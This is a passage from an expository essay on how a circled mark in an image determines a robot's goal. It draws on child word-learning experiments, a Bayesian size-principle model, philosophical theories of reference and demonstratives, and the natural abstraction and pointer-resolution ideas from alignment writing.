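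McCarthy's point also applies to the handle. Someone who already sees the table as a collection of objects will naturally take the circle to mean the mug. A system that works on patches of an image may have no preference for whole objects.

### What children assume about new words

Experiments have identified several assumptions children use to narrow down what a new word could mean. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) summarize the main ones in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*. The psychologist Ellen Markman proposed that children take a new noun to refer to a whole object, and in 1988 she and Gwyn Wachtel found that three-year-olds preferred the whole object to a noticeable part of it. Markman also proposed that children expect nouns to name kinds of thing. In a 1984 experiment, three-year-olds who learned a new word for a German shepherd extended it to a poodle and not to a bone, although bones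 are associated with dogs.

Another assumption concerns shape. Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones (1988) taught children the word "dax" for a wooden toy. According to Scientific American, the researchers then brought out seven other toys. Some had the same shape but were larger or smaller, some were made of cloth or sponge, and some had the original size and texture but a different shape. The researchers asked of each toy, "is this a dax?", and sometimes held up two and asked which was the dax. Two-year-olds preferred toys that matched the original in shape over those that matched it in size or texture, a preference psychologists call the shape bias. If a child with this bias learned a word from the red mug, they would probably apply it to the blue mug before the tomato.

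The bias may be partly learned. *Shape and the first hundred nouns* (Robinson, 2004) reports a study of eight children with a median age of 17 months. Researchers tested them every three weeks, starting when they used fewer than 25 nouns. The children paid more attention to shape as they learned more nouns. This is weak evidence about which change caused the other, because the study was small and had no comparison group that learned fewer nouns. Some psychologists also think that children care mainly about an object's kind and use shape as a clue to it. That would make little difference with ordinary mugs, but it would matter with a candle moulded to look like a mug.

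None of these assumptions is absolute. In an experiment Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett published in 1978, an adult asked children for "the chromium tray, not the blue one", when the other tray was olive green. Many children understood that "chromium" was a colour, and about half remembered which colour around five weeks later.

### One example and three examples

A learner who expects a word to name a kind of whole object still has to decide how broad the kind is. If someone calls a Dalmatian a "fep", the word could mean Dalmatian, dog or animal. Xu and Tenenbaum tested how people choose and whether more examples change their choice.

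In their first experiment, 22 adults helped Mr. Frog, a puppet who spoke another language, pick out the objects he wanted. They saw photographs of either one or three examples of a new word, then picked out the others from 24 test photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles. The third experiment used toys with 36 three- and four-year-olds, and the experimenter asked about ten of the toys, one at a time. The table gives the percentage of test objects to which each group extended the word. The percentages are averaged over animals, vegetables and vehicles, and the dogs in the table stand for all three.

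| Examples shown | Same narrow kind (Dalmatian) | Same everyday kind (dog) | Same broad kind (animal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, one example | 96 | 76 | 9 |
| Adults, three of one narrow kind | 95 | 16 | 1 |
| Children, one example | 96 | 40 | 17 |
| Children, three of one narrow kind | 94 | 6 | 0 |

Most adults were willing to call other dogs feps after seeing one Dalmatian, but few were after seeing three, even though the third Dalmatian is just as consistent with "dog" as the first. But when the three examples were different kinds of animal, adults extended the word to 87% of the other animals.

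In the children's experiment, the number of times children heard the word doesn't explain why some of them narrowed its meaning. The experimenter labelled the same toy three times in the one-example condition, so both groups heard the word equally often, but children narrowed it only when they saw three separate objects. For a robot, this suggests that three photographs of one mug should not count as three mugs.

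### The size principle

Xu and Tenenbaum explain this narrowing with Bayesian inference, a way of calculating how evidence should change the probabilities of competing hypotheses. Each hypothesis h is a set of objects that the word or mark might cover. It begins with a prior probability, p(h), and the examples, X, change this to

p(h | X) = p(X | h) p(h) / Σ p(X | h′) p(h′)

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses. The likelihood, p(X | h), is the probability of getting these examples if h is correct. Suppose that the teacher picks examples at random from the intended set, and may pick the same object twice. If the set contains |h| objects, each has a chance of 1/|h| of being picked. The picks are independent, so for n examples

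p(X | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ

provided that every example belongs to h. If one doesn't, the likelihood is 0. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle. Small sets give a higher probability to the examples they contain, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples.

Suppose a house contains 40 mugs, 10 of them red, and 100 red things, including those 10 mugs. The owner wants red mugs, any mug or any red thing, and the robot assigns a prior of one third to each. She marks one red mug. The likelihoods are 1/10, 1/40 and 1/100, which add up to 0.135, so the probability of "red mugs" is 0.1/0.135, or about 0.74. If she marks three red mugs, each likelihood is cubed.

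| Candidate goal | Objects in the set | After one red mug | After three red mugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red mugs | 10 | 0.74 | 0.984 |
| Any mug | 40 | 0.19 | 0.015 |
| Any red thing | 100 | 0.07 | 0.001 |

If the owner wanted any mug, three random picks would all be red only one time in 64. That would be a suspicious coincidence, so the robot lowers its probability that the owner wants any mug. Since "any mug" is the only candidate that includes a blue one, the probability that a blue mug is acceptable falls from 0.19 to 0.015.

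The calculation still depends heavily on which candidates are on the list. "This mug" is a set with one member, so adding it to the list with an equal prior would give it a probability of about 0.88 after one example. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that a learner who gave every possible set of objects an equal prior would always favour the set containing just the examples, and so would never generalize. To generalize, the learner needs a prior that gives most sets little or no probability.

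On the second view, similarity provides that prior. Xu and Tenenbaum had the adults rate the similarity of pairs of the objects from 1 to 9, and used a computer to group the objects into a tree of nested clusters. Each cluster, apart from two very narrow ones, was a hypothesis. They gave higher priors to clusters that stood apart from their neighbours and used the average dissimilarity within a cluster as a stand-in for its size. The predictions correlated at 0.89 with the adults' choices, and at 0.99 once the researchers added a preference for everyday kinds such as dogs. Without that preference, the predictions correlated at 0.91 with the children's choices.

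These ratings only partly answer the complaint about circularity. The adults gave them after the word-learning task, and the researchers told them to base the ratings on whatever had mattered to their choices in it. Ratings from people who had never done the task would have been a stronger test. The model's success with the children is more impressive because they gave no ratings of their own, although the model used the adults' tree.

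Similarity was also not enough without the size principle. Xu and Tenenbaum tried models that extended a word to new objects according to how closely they resembled the examples. These models did fairly well after one example but failed to narrow the word's meaning sharply after three.

### When more examples add nothing

The size principle applies only if the examples come from the intended set. Suppose instead that someone picks objects without regard to what the owner wants, and she then says whether each one is acceptable. Let q(X) be the probability of picking these particular objects. It is the same whichever goal she has, so when she accepts all of them, the likelihood is q(X) for every candidate that fits and 0 for the rest. The q(X) cancels in Bayes' rule, leaving

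p(h | X) = p(h) / Σ p(h′)

with the sum now running only over candidates that fit. In the mug example each candidate stays at one third after one red mug, after three, or after 300.

Xu and Tenenbaum tested separately whether people notice this difference. In one condition the experimenter chose three similar objects and called each a fep. In the other she chose only the first, then offered the children a sticker if they could point to two more. Children who wanted the sticker picked objects very like the first, so all three examples came from one narrow kind, as in the first condition. But because the children had chosen two of them, the examples were not a random sample of feps. Both children and adults extended the word more broadly in this condition.

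A limited supply of objects can have the same effect even when the owner chooses among them. If she picks from a cupboard that holds only the ten red mugs, each mug has a one-in-ten chance under all three hypotheses, and the probabilities again stay at one third. This is common in robot training. If a laboratory's only mug is red, every training picture of a mug will show a red one, whether or not the researchers care about colour. A robot that used the size principle on these pictures would become confident that colour matters only because the laboratory had no other mugs.

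Many learning systems don't use the size principle. Xu and Tenenbaum tested a simple neural network that strengthens the link between a feature and a word whenever the two occur together. Every Dalmatian has the features of both dogs and Dalmatians, so three Dalmatians strengthened both links equally, and the network did not narrow the word's meaning to Dalmatians. They argue that standard networks trained on such correlations have the same problem, though designers could add some version of the principle.

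### A network with different similarities

On the second view, the same mark will pick out a different target for a network whose sense of similarity differs from ours. Suppose a person and a network each judge how different two things are by adding a penalty for each feature that differs. The person's penalties are 3 for shape, 2 for colour and 1 for place. The network's are 1 for shape, 3 for colour and 1 for place. Both see the red mug circled when it is to the left of the plate, and the next day they see the rearranged table.

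| Object on the rearranged table | Differs in | Person's total | Network's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red mug, right of the plate | place | 1 | 1 |
| Blue mug, in the old spot | colour | 2 | 3 |
| Tomato, beside the blue mug | shape and place | 4 | 2 |

The person and the network both choose the red mug, so the owner sees nothing wrong. If the red mug is in the dishwasher, the person chooses the blue mug and the network chooses the tomato. A network with a penalty of 3 for place and 1 for each other feature would take the blue mug even when the red one is in view. The policy that Yu and colleagues trained without random shifts seems to have had a similar preference for place. Researchers have tested trained agents and vision-language models for such preferences among colour, shape and other features.

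A learner's sense of similarity can also affect how the size principle applies. In Xu and Tenenbaum's model, the size of a set depends on how different its members seem. If a network represents red things as nearly identical, "any red thing" will be a small set for it, and three red mugs may make it more confident that the tomato is acceptable.

In a passage that *Evolution Quotes* (2012) reproduces, Quine describes people's sense of similarity as an innate animal trait that natural selection probably shaped, since it lets us form reasonably successful expectations. He adds that it changes as people mature and that science eventually replaces it with its own standards. A network's sense of similarity comes from its design and training data rather than from this evolutionary history, so people have less reason to assume that it matches theirs.

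This view explains the network's choice better than it explains what is wrong with it. The tomato is the closest match to the missing mug by the network's standard. The owner will call the choice a mistake, but to agree with her we need some reason to prefer her sense of similarity over the network's.

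## Third view: the world picks the target

The second view left open why the owner's sense of similarity should count for more than the network's. On the third view, the nature of the circled object determines the target, and neither sense of similarity does. If the owner circles the tomato and says "this kind of thing", she has picked out tomatoes, and any new object either is one or isn't, however she or the robot would sort it. A wax tomato may look more like the circled one than an unripe green tomato does, but only the green one belongs to the kind. A learner that chooses the wax one has made a mistake, even if it followed its own sense of similarity perfectly.

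### Naming a kind from a sample

The view grew out of an argument about names. Many philosophers had held that a name refers to whatever fits the description a speaker associates with it. Saul Kripke objected in the early 1970s that speakers often know too little for that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) recounts one of his examples, the physicist Richard Feynman. Some people know only that Feynman was a physicist, which is true of many others, yet when they ask "Who is Feynman?" they are asking about him. The causal theory of reference explains this in two steps. Someone first names a person or thing, typically while looking at it. Other people then pick up the name in conversation and refer to the same thing because a chain of conversations connects them to the original naming.

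Kripke and Hilary Putnam extended this account to natural kinds, groupings such as gold, water or tigers that supposedly exist in nature regardless of people's interests. In *Meaning and Reference*, Putnam (1973) imagines pointing to a glass and saying "this liquid is called water". From then on, "water" applies to whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass. Finding out what makes two samples the same liquid may take a lot of science, but the word applies to the right things in the meantime.

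To show this, Putnam describes a planet called Twin Earth. It is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is a different compound, XYZ, which looks and behaves like water. In 1750 no one on either planet knew any chemistry that could distinguish the two. An English speaker on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have had all the same thoughts and feelings, yet one was talking about H₂O and the other about XYZ. Putnam concludes that "meanings" are not in the head. His rule for the word applies to every possible world W and everything x in W:

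x is water in W if and only if x is the same liquid as *this*

where "this" always means the stuff in the glass in the actual world. If it meant whatever filled the glass in W, XYZ would count as water in a world where the glass held XYZ.

Most speakers can also rely on other people's knowledge. Putnam says he can't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still refers to elms because experts in his community can tell them apart. Similarly, a robot that can't tell wax from fruit might have real tomatoes as its goal if it defers to someone who can. Shah and colleagues define goals by behaviour, so on their definition this deference matters only if it affects what the robot would do. A robot that puts a wax tomato back when a person tells it the tomato is wax is plausibly pursuing real tomatoes, while one that keeps it is pursuing things that look like tomatoes.

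Naming a kind by pointing to a sample can fail if the sample is poor. Putnam says that if the glass turns out to hold gin, he doesn't intend his definition of "water" to stand. Kripke required most of the initial sample to belong to "one uniform substance or kind", as *Externalism without Essentialism* notes. Training pictures in which half the circled tomatoes are wax would fail this condition, though a network could still learn something from the pictures.

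### One echidna, many kinds

Even a good sample belongs to several kinds. *Defending the pure causal-historical theory of reference fixing for natural kind terms* (Reinikainen, 2024) quotes Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny's example of an echidna, which is also a monotreme (a mammal that lays eggs), a mammal and a vertebrate. Someone who points to it and names "that kind" is in causal contact with a member of all four. An assistant who goes to find another needs to know which kind the speaker named, because a platypus would count if it was monotremes, a dog if it was mammals, and a frog if it was vertebrates.

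This is the qua problem, from the Latin for "as". The speaker names the animal *as* an echidna, and the theory has to explain what makes that so. Similar problems arise because the speaker could instead be naming a part of the animal or a brief stage of its life, as in Quine's rabbit example. Devitt and Sterelny do not conclude that reference is indeterminate. They think people clearly name species on some occasions and wider groups on others, and they want to know what makes the difference.

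Even chemistry, which supplies the standard examples of natural kinds, has this problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *Natural kinds*, benzyl alcohol is both an alcohol and a derivative of benzene, and it undergoes the characteristic reactions of each. Neither class contains the other. A chemist who points to a flask of it and says "more of this kind" could mean either class, and both are chemically real.

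### Adding a description

Devitt and Sterelny suggest a hybrid theory, in which reference depends on both the speaker's causal contact with the sample and a description. If she thinks "that animal species", she rules out mammals in general, the animal's spines and its left side. She needn't have the thought consciously, but the description has to exclude something, and "that thing" would exclude too little to help. The text that accompanies many marked images narrows the target in the same way, since "fetch this vegetable" excludes the tomato's colour and its place on the table.

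Philip Kitcher and Kyle Stanford propose a less demanding description. The speaker notices several properties of the samples and guesses that some common inner structure helps cause them all. If the guess is right, the word refers to whatever has that structure. A person could name water this way without knowing any chemistry.

Hybrid theories also explain why some words refer to nothing. Chemists once introduced "phlogiston" for a substance that burning things were supposed to release. They were in contact with real fires, so a theory based on contact alone would seem to give the word a referent. The word has no referent on the hybrid theory, because nothing fits the description.

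The same feature causes problems in other cases. Kripke thought that if cats turned out to be demons, we should say that cats are not animals, rather than that there are no cats. A speaker who had named them "that animal species" would have to say that there are no cats. Reinikainen adds that the theory may lead to a regress. If a person needs the concept of an animal species to name cats, she must already have acquired a word or concept for animal species, and by the same reasoning she needed another description to acquire it. Children also learn "dog" before "animal", which would be surprising if they needed the broader word to fix what the narrower one refers to.

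A sceptic can also reinterpret the description. Douglas (2018), in *The Qua-Problem and Meaning Scepticism*, discusses an example from Martin Kusch in which someone names a baby "Kripke" while thinking of him as an individual. The sceptic suggests that "individual" might mean something made up of one man until 2006 and another man afterwards. Douglas replies that other speakers would not accept this use of "individual", and that what they accept depends on the word's causal history. This is a sensible answer, but it makes the third view depend on the first. A community's past uses of "individual" are also finite, so the third view faces the same difficulty about how a custom extends to new cases.

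### Doing without the description

Richard Miller tried to solve the problem with causes alone. Jutronić (2019), in *The Qua Problem and the Proposed Solutions*, gives his condition. A speaker S who perceives an object x can attach a name to a kind Q

if x, as a Q, causes S to acquire a reliable ability to tell Qs from other things.

Someone who sees a kangaroo becomes able to recognize kangaroos. The animal is also a marsupial and a tourist attraction, but Miller says it produced this ability because it is a kangaroo. The speaker needn't know which of its features were responsible, and small children learn to recognize kangaroos without having any suitable descriptions.

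Jutronić is unconvinced, because a speaker who meets a kangaroo also meets a marsupial, and Miller doesn't explain why one kind takes priority over the other. People can also name a kind they are bad at recognizing.

Engineers could test which feature of the sample gave a neural network its ability by training one copy on pictures of a red mug and another on the same pictures with a red ball replacing the mug. If both copies learned to pick out red things, the mug's colour was probably what mattered. But Miller's condition would then imply that, for this network, the circle refers to red things. The owner would have no grounds for complaint, because the condition describes what the network learned, so the network's own tendencies have again decided the target.

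Reinikainen tries to find the answer in the object's causal structure instead. He borrows the idea of a super-explanatory property, one that explains most of the other properties that members of a kind have in common. A cat has whiskers, hunts and looks cute. Its ancestry and genes explain all of this, whereas having whiskers doesn't explain why it hunts. Being a mammal explains some of what a speaker sees, but less than being a cat does. If M, F and C are the sets of visible properties explained by its being a mammal, a feline and a cat, and A is the set of all its visible properties, then

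M ⊂ F ⊂ C ⊆ A

and only C covers nearly all of A. The word therefore attaches to cats. To name animals in general, the speaker has to see a variety of species, so that being an animal is what explains the features they share. The adults in Xu and Tenenbaum's experiment drew a similar conclusion when the three examples of a word were different kinds of animal.

The proposal is better at excluding kinds that are too broad than kinds that are too narrow. Being a Siamese cat explains the whiskers and also the dark face and pale coat, so it explains at least as much as being a cat does. If the target is the kind that explains the most, pointing to one Siamese would name the breed. If explaining most of the properties is enough, both kinds qualify and the proposal doesn't choose between them. Reinikainen acknowledges that he hasn't shown why a speaker names a whole cat and not a temporary stage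 of one.

More samples may help. In *Indeterminacy and reference*, Raatikainen describes Devitt's idea of multiple grounding, in which people reattach a word to the world each time they apply it to something in front of them. A word that was indeterminate at first can become more precise this way. But if every sample is both an echidna and a monotreme, repetition alone doesn't settle which of the two the word refers to. In *On Determining Reference* (1997), Devitt doubts that causal history alone can solve the qua problem, and he later wondered whether it was a problem for psychology rather than philosophy. If psychology has the answer, it will probably involve which groupings people find natural, as the second view does.

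### Lewis on natural properties

Putnam also argued, in a way that resembles Quine's argument from proxy functions, that if the only requirement on an interpretation of our words is that it make our theories true, then countless bizarre interpretations meet it. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, David Lewis (1983) replies that reference also depends on how eligible a thing is to be referred to, and that eligibility depends on natural properties.

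"Natural" is a technical term here. Every possible collection of things, however miscellaneous, has a corresponding property, so any two objects share infinitely many properties. Only a few of these, the natural ones, make for real resemblance or help explain what things cause. For example, negative charge is a far more natural property than one that covers both negatively charged things and the parts of spoons (Dorr and Hawthorne, *Naturalness*).

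Eligibility comes in degrees. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, ranks silver things above metal things, metal things above green things, and green things above grue ones. He also applies the idea to individual objects. A cat called Bruce has a clear boundary, where the density and chemistry of matter change abruptly. The cat-shaped chunk of air and other matter that is always a few steps behind him has no such boundary, so "Bruce" refers to the cat.

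By this standard, the mug on the table is a highly eligible target and the spot to the left of the plate is a poor one. The mug's handle falls in between because nothing changes abruptly where it joins the cup, though it becomes a better candidate if it breaks off. Psychologists find that children prefer whole objects, and this standard gives that preference a basis in the world.

Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, explains how Lewis measures naturalness. Take a language whose basic predicates stand only for perfectly natural properties, which Lewis expected physics to discover. A property is less natural the longer its shortest definition in that language. An interpretation I of a whole vocabulary then does well if it fits what speakers say and gives their words natural referents. One simple way to write this is

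score(I) = fit(I) − c · Σ length(I(w))

where I(w) is what the word w refers to, the sum runs over the words, and c sets how much naturalness matters compared with fit.

This answers Goodman's point that speakers of a grue-and-bleen language could define "green" by mentioning a time. Their definition is irrelevant because only length in the language of natural properties counts. In that language, a definition of "grue" must include the definitions of green and blue, plus the time, so it is longer than either.

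Eligibility also has to be a fact, not another belief. Putnam objected that any further requirement would just be more theory, which people could interpret as freely as the rest. Lewis replies that a correct interpretation has to satisfy the requirement itself, whether or not anyone has stated it. So the correct interpretation of the robot owner's circle favours natural properties even if she doesn't know which properties are natural.

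Still, fit can outweigh naturalness. Otherwise, the word "grue" could not mean grue. Suppose the owner wants the red mug until Friday, and after that whatever stands left of the plate, because a guest will be laying the table. Her goal is unnatural, so an interpreter who looked only for the most natural target would get it wrong.

### Tidy tables and gifts

Most household goals are hard to define in physical terms. Williams doubts that anyone knows how to define shoes, string or sealing wax in microphysical terms, and "tidy" looks harder still. A tidy table may be bare in one house and set for four in another. Two mugs from one factory can match in every physical respect that matters to their use even if only one was a gift, because being a gift depends on what people did with the mug.

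Williams considers three repairs. One is to count some properties from sciences such as biology and geology as perfectly natural too. This shortens the definition of a tomato, but it isn't clear that it shortens the definition of a gift. Another is to treat "more natural than" as basic and give up definitions from physics. People find it plausible that biological kinds are more natural than artefacts. But an interpretation assigns referents to many words at once, and Williams shows that rankings of single properties may not combine into a ranking of interpretations. For example, with three words, interpretation A can beat B on two of them, B can beat C on two, and C can beat A on two.

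The third repair replaces the language of physics with an ordinary one such as English. Shoes and gifts then have very short definitions. But it is hard to say why English should determine what French speakers mean. If they apply "vert" to a range of shades slightly bluer than green, an English standard would wrongly shift the word's meaning toward green.

Even biology doesn't supply a single set of kinds. Some biologists define a species by which populations interbreed and others by common descent, and the two definitions give different results for organisms that reproduce asexually. The word "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and Raatikainen cites it as a kind that may have been shaped by interests such as those of craftsmen. Putnam also thought that interests play a part. He said that it depends on the context whether tiger-like animals from Mars with a silicon chemistry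 would be tigers. If so, the circled object and the world don't fully determine the target, and people have to settle the rest.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis, a related idea in AI alignment associated with the researcher John Wentworth, is a prediction about learners rather than a claim about reference. It predicts that a wide range of learners will converge on the same high-level concepts because the structure of the world makes those concepts useful. A mug contains an enormous number of atoms, but its position, shape and contents are enough to predict nearly all its effects on the rest of the kitchen. Any system with limited memory that has to predict or move mugs therefore has a reason to track those facts and ignore the atoms.

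If the hypothesis is true, a rough pointer may be enough. The owner's circle includes some table and excludes part of the rim, but a robot that has a concept of a mug, and none of a mug without part of its rim, will use the nearest concept it has. The hypothesis also fits artefacts better than Lewis's account does, because mugs need no short definition in physics as long as it is useful to represent them. It is less clear that a robot trained only on camera images would form a concept of a gift, since a mug that was a gift looks the same as an identical one that was bought. The concept would be much more useful to a system trained on human writing.

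Researchers can test for convergence by comparing which images different networks treat as alike. For each image i in a test set, take the k images nearest to it according to network A, and the k nearest according to network B. Call these sets N_A(i) and N_B(i). The average overlap is

overlap(A, B) = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

The overlap is 1 if the networks always select the same neighbours. If they select at random from n images, the expected overlap is k/(n − 1), which is 0.01 for 1,001 images and k = 10. An overlap of 0.2 would be 20 times the chance level, but the networks would still differ on eight of every ten neighbours.

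The score also depends on k. In the earlier example, the person and the network both ranked the red mug as most similar to the circled one, but the person ranked the blue mug second and the network ranked the tomato second. Their overlap for that image is 1 when k = 1 and one half when k = 2. The score can therefore be high even when the two disagree in the way that sends a robot to the tomato.

Networks may also agree for reasons that don't support the hypothesis. Two networks trained on the same photographs could both learn to associate mugs with the left of the plate because the photographs always showed them there. To support the hypothesis, agreement should persist when the training data, the network's design and the task change.

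### When the learner's concepts change

Even if convergence is real, a pointer could still be ambiguous. *The Pointer Resolution Problem*, an online post about alignment, argues that systems learn concepts only as precisely as their training requires. The post considers a proposal to find an AI system's internal concept of what people want, then rewire the part of the system that searches for plans so that it aims at that concept. The system might behave well for a while. But as it learned finer distinctions, the old concept could develop in several ways, and the rewiring would not determine which version was now the goal.

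The post compares this to meeting an eighteenth-century altruist who asks whether animals have souls so he can decide whether to eat meat. He cares about something, but "soul" is a poor pointer to it, and a helpful person has to work out which modern idea comes closest.

The robot could face a small version of this. Suppose it has one concept for mugs, teacups and beakers, because it never had to tell them apart, and engineers make that concept its goal. When it later learns the difference, it might keep fetching all three or fetch only mugs, and the original connection is consistent with both. Even if the engineers knew exactly what they wanted, that wouldn't help, because they could only connect the goal to a concept the robot already had.

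When a word turns out to fit two things, people sometimes keep it for both and sometimes settle on one. They kept "jade" for two minerals after learning that they were different. Newton's use of "mass", as Williams explains, fitted both rest mass and a relativistic mass that also counts energy of motion. Later physics separated the two, and physicists now usually reserve the word for rest mass and read Newton as having meant that all along. Lewis could say that rest mass was the more natural candidate, but with mugs and teacups there may be no more natural candidate.

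The post's remedy is to keep training the system on the goal as it learns, for example by making the goal part of the reward, so that the concept becomes more precise along with the rest of what the system learns. This requires a good specification of the goal from the start, and the post warns that training on a weak stand-in is risky.

One commenter suggests choosing actions that do well under every reading. If T₁, …, T_N measure success on the N possible readings, the system could maximize the smallest of them. Another proposes maximizing

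log T₁ + log T₂ + … + log T_N

which penalizes failure on any one reading heavily, but still rewards an improvement on one that costs the others nothing. The second commenter doubts that the method is practical, because the number of readings could grow too fast for a system to track. It also works only if the system can list the readings, including those that depend on distinctions it hasn't yet learned.

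A different reply is that language models make the problem easier. A model trained on trillions of words of human text has learned what people mean by their concepts, including confused ones such as souls and fictional ones such as vampires. It doesn't have to divide up the world as people do, as long as it knows what they are pointing to. The commenter who argues this concedes that other material in a prompt can easily disturb the model's response. The reply also conflicts with the idea that the world alone picks the target. Vampires have no real nature for a pointer to pick out, so a model can identify them only by knowing what people have in mind.

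## Fourth view: the pointer's intention picks the target

What people have in mind matters for ordinary targets as well as for vampires. On the fourth view, a person who draws a circle is telling the viewer something, and the target is whatever she meant by the circle, as long as she gave the viewer a fair chance of recognizing what she meant. If the robot's owner circles the red mug because she wants that one back, the blue mug is the wrong target, no matter how similar the robot finds the two or how natural a kind mugs are.

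### Meaning something by a mark

In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) compares spots that mean measles with three rings on a bus's bell that mean the bus is full. The spots mean measles only if the patient has measles, but the rings can mean the bus is full even when it isn't, if the conductor has made a mistake. Grice asks what gives the rings this kind of meaning.

He denies that conditioning is enough for meaning. People put on tail coats when they expect to go to a dance, and others learn to infer this from the coat, but putting on a tail coat isn't a way of saying so. By this standard, a policy's trained response to a green highlight doesn't show that the highlight means anything to it.

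Intending to influence someone isn't enough to mean something either. A murderer might leave another man's handkerchief at the scene to mislead a detective, but he doesn't mean anything by it, since his plan depends on the detective not noticing the intention. Making the intention open isn't enough on its own. Grice imagines showing Mr. X a photograph of Mrs. X with another man. The photograph would make Mr. X suspicious even if he had found it by accident, whereas a drawing of the same scene would do so only if he took it as an attempt to tell him something and not as a doodle. Grice concludes that a person means something by an act if she intends it to have an effect on an audience through their recognizing that intention. The same applies to requests. Someone who points a greedy visitor to the door means that he should leave, but someone who gets him to go by throwing a pound note out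 of the window doesn't.

In a marked image, the photograph shows where the mug is regardless of what anyone intends, but the circle drawn on it indicates a goal only if the viewer takes it as a message. Suppose someone puts a wet cup on a printed copy of the picture and leaves a ring around the red mug. Nobody meant anything by the ring, so on Grice's account it sets no goal. A policy that had learned to fetch whatever lies inside a ring would probably fetch the mug anyway.

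Grice also separates what a person means from what she hopes will follow. If the owner circles a crack to inform the robot that the mug is damaged, and hopes the robot will use another one, her hope isn't part of what she means by the circle. The robot could fully understand the circle and still not know that she wants it to use another mug.

### How a viewer works out the intention

Relevance theory, which Deirdre Wilson and Dan Sperber developed from Grice's work, describes how an audience recognizes an intention. *Relevance Theory* (Wilson and Sperber, 2004) gives the example of a guest with an empty glass. If he quietly leaves it where his host will see it, she may conclude he might like another drink. If he waves it at her, she can conclude he would like one. By waving it, he shows that he wants her to notice something, which gives her reason to assume it is worth noticing.

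According to the theory, an audience may assume that a signal is worth the effort of interpreting and that it is the most relevant one the communicator was able and willing to give. They should therefore consider interpretations in the order they come to mind and stop at the first that meets these expectations. A communicator who wants to be understood will choose a signal for which the first satisfactory interpretation is the right one.

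This helps rule out the handle. The owner could have circled only the handle just as easily, so a circle round the whole mug suggests that she wants the mug. However, the procedure relies on the same interpretations coming to mind first for both parties. For a network that groups red things together, "any red thing" might come first. So the fourth view still needs the shared sense of similarity that the second view describes.

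The owner's intention may also be vague. *Beyond Speaker's Meaning* (Sperber and Wilson, 2015) contrasts someone who points to a clock when asked the time, which conveys something definite, with someone who points to dark clouds during a walk, which conveys only roughly that it may rain and that the walkers should perhaps turn back. When the owner circled the red mug, she may never have considered whether a blue one would do. If so, her intention doesn't settle the matter, and if she later says that the blue one is fine, she is making a new decision rather than reporting an earlier one. This gap differs from Quine's indeterminacy because the two answers lead to different behaviour.

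### Carnap's portrait

Intention and gesture usually agree, so it is hard to see which of them determines the target. In "Dthat" (1978), the philosopher David Kaplan imagines a case in which they conflict. Without looking, he points over his shoulder at the place on his wall where a portrait of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap has long hung, and says that it is a picture of one of the greatest philosophers of the twentieth century. Unknown to him, someone has replaced the portrait with a picture of Spiro Agnew, the American politician. Kaplan intends to talk about Carnap's picture but points at Agnew's. He concludes that he has said something false about the picture of Agnew.

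On this verdict the gesture overrides the intention, but a gesture alone can't distinguish a dog from its coat, or Quine's rabbit from its parts. Reimer (1992), in *Three Views of Demonstrative Reference*, argues that the speaker's intention selects the dog from the things in the finger's path, but can't select anything outside that path. Seltzer, in *Demonstrative Reference*, imagines reaching for a friend's coffee mug and hearing "Be careful, that's hot". He pulls his hand back, but the friend explains that only the coffee is hot. "That" could have referred to the mug or the coffee, and the friend's intention decides which.

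Some philosophers have tried to replace intentions with public cues. Howard Wettstein argued that when someone points and says "That is my dog", the word "dog" excludes the coat. Reimer replies with a speaker who mistakes Spot for Fido, nods vaguely toward both dogs, and tells Fido's owner, "That's your dog Fido". The cues favour Fido, which would make the statement true, but the speaker seems to have said something false about Spot.

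In "Demonstratives", Kaplan compared a demonstration to a description that presents an object in a particular way, but he later changed his mind. In "Afterthoughts" (1989), which Seltzer quotes, he calls the intention that directs the pointing "criterial" and the pointing "a mere externalization" of that intention. On this view, the gesture only helps the audience, as speaking slowly does.

This later theory risks letting people mean anything by anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a speaker who deliberately points at a picture of Boris Johnson and says "that", intending to refer to a photograph hidden in a desk drawer. Most philosophers doubt that the speaker could refer to the photograph this way. Bach, in *Paving the Road to Reference*, restricts the theory to the intention that a speaker expects the audience to recognize. Kaplan expected his audience to look at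 the picture behind him, so he referred to that picture, although he was wrong about which one it was.

Seltzer objects that this makes the theory true by definition, because whatever a speaker points at will count as what he intended. The encyclopedia raises a different problem, which is that a speaker who sincerely believed his audience could read his mind might expect them to recognize the photograph in the drawer. Reimer's requirement that the target lie in the direction of the gesture excludes this case more simply. Devitt (2021) thinks intentions are unnecessary here, because perceiving an object already connects the speaker's word to it.

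The same conflict can arise with the mug. Suppose the red mug was a present, and a guest breaks it and replaces it with an identical one. The next morning the owner circles the replacement in a new photograph, thinking it is her present. On Bach's account, the circle refers to the replacement, and a robot that brings it has read the mark correctly. But her goal was to get the present, which no longer exists. A robot that knew about the accident could help her more by telling her about it than by fetching the replacement.

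### Infants and shared activities

Infants take a pointer's intention into account before they can say much. *Infants use shared experience to interpret pointing gestures* (Liebal, Behne and colleagues, 2009) describes a father who points to his daughter's backpack. He could mean that she should do her homework or that her missing keys may be inside. She needs to work out what he is pointing at and why, and Liebal and colleagues suggest that shared experience helps her do both.

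In their first study, 24 infants aged 18 months and 24 aged 14 months each did a puzzle with one adult, who left the room when the last piece turned out to be missing. The infants then tidied objects into a basket with another adult. After the first adult returned, one of the two adults pointed to an orange cardboard triangle on the floor and said "Oh, there!" The triangle could be either the missing piece or something else to tidy away. Most of the 18-month-olds put it in the puzzle if their puzzle partner pointed, and in the basket if their tidying partner did. The 14-month-olds' responses didn't depend on who pointed. An observer who didn't know the condition couldn't tell which activity any of the gestures related to.

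The second study was easier. In each age group, 30 infants each tidied up with one adult. Then either that adult or one who hadn't joined in pointed to a new object. Every infant took part in both conditions. The table shows how many put the object in the basket.

| Age | Tidying partner pointed | Other adult pointed |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 14 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| 14 months | 11 of 30 | 5 of 30 |

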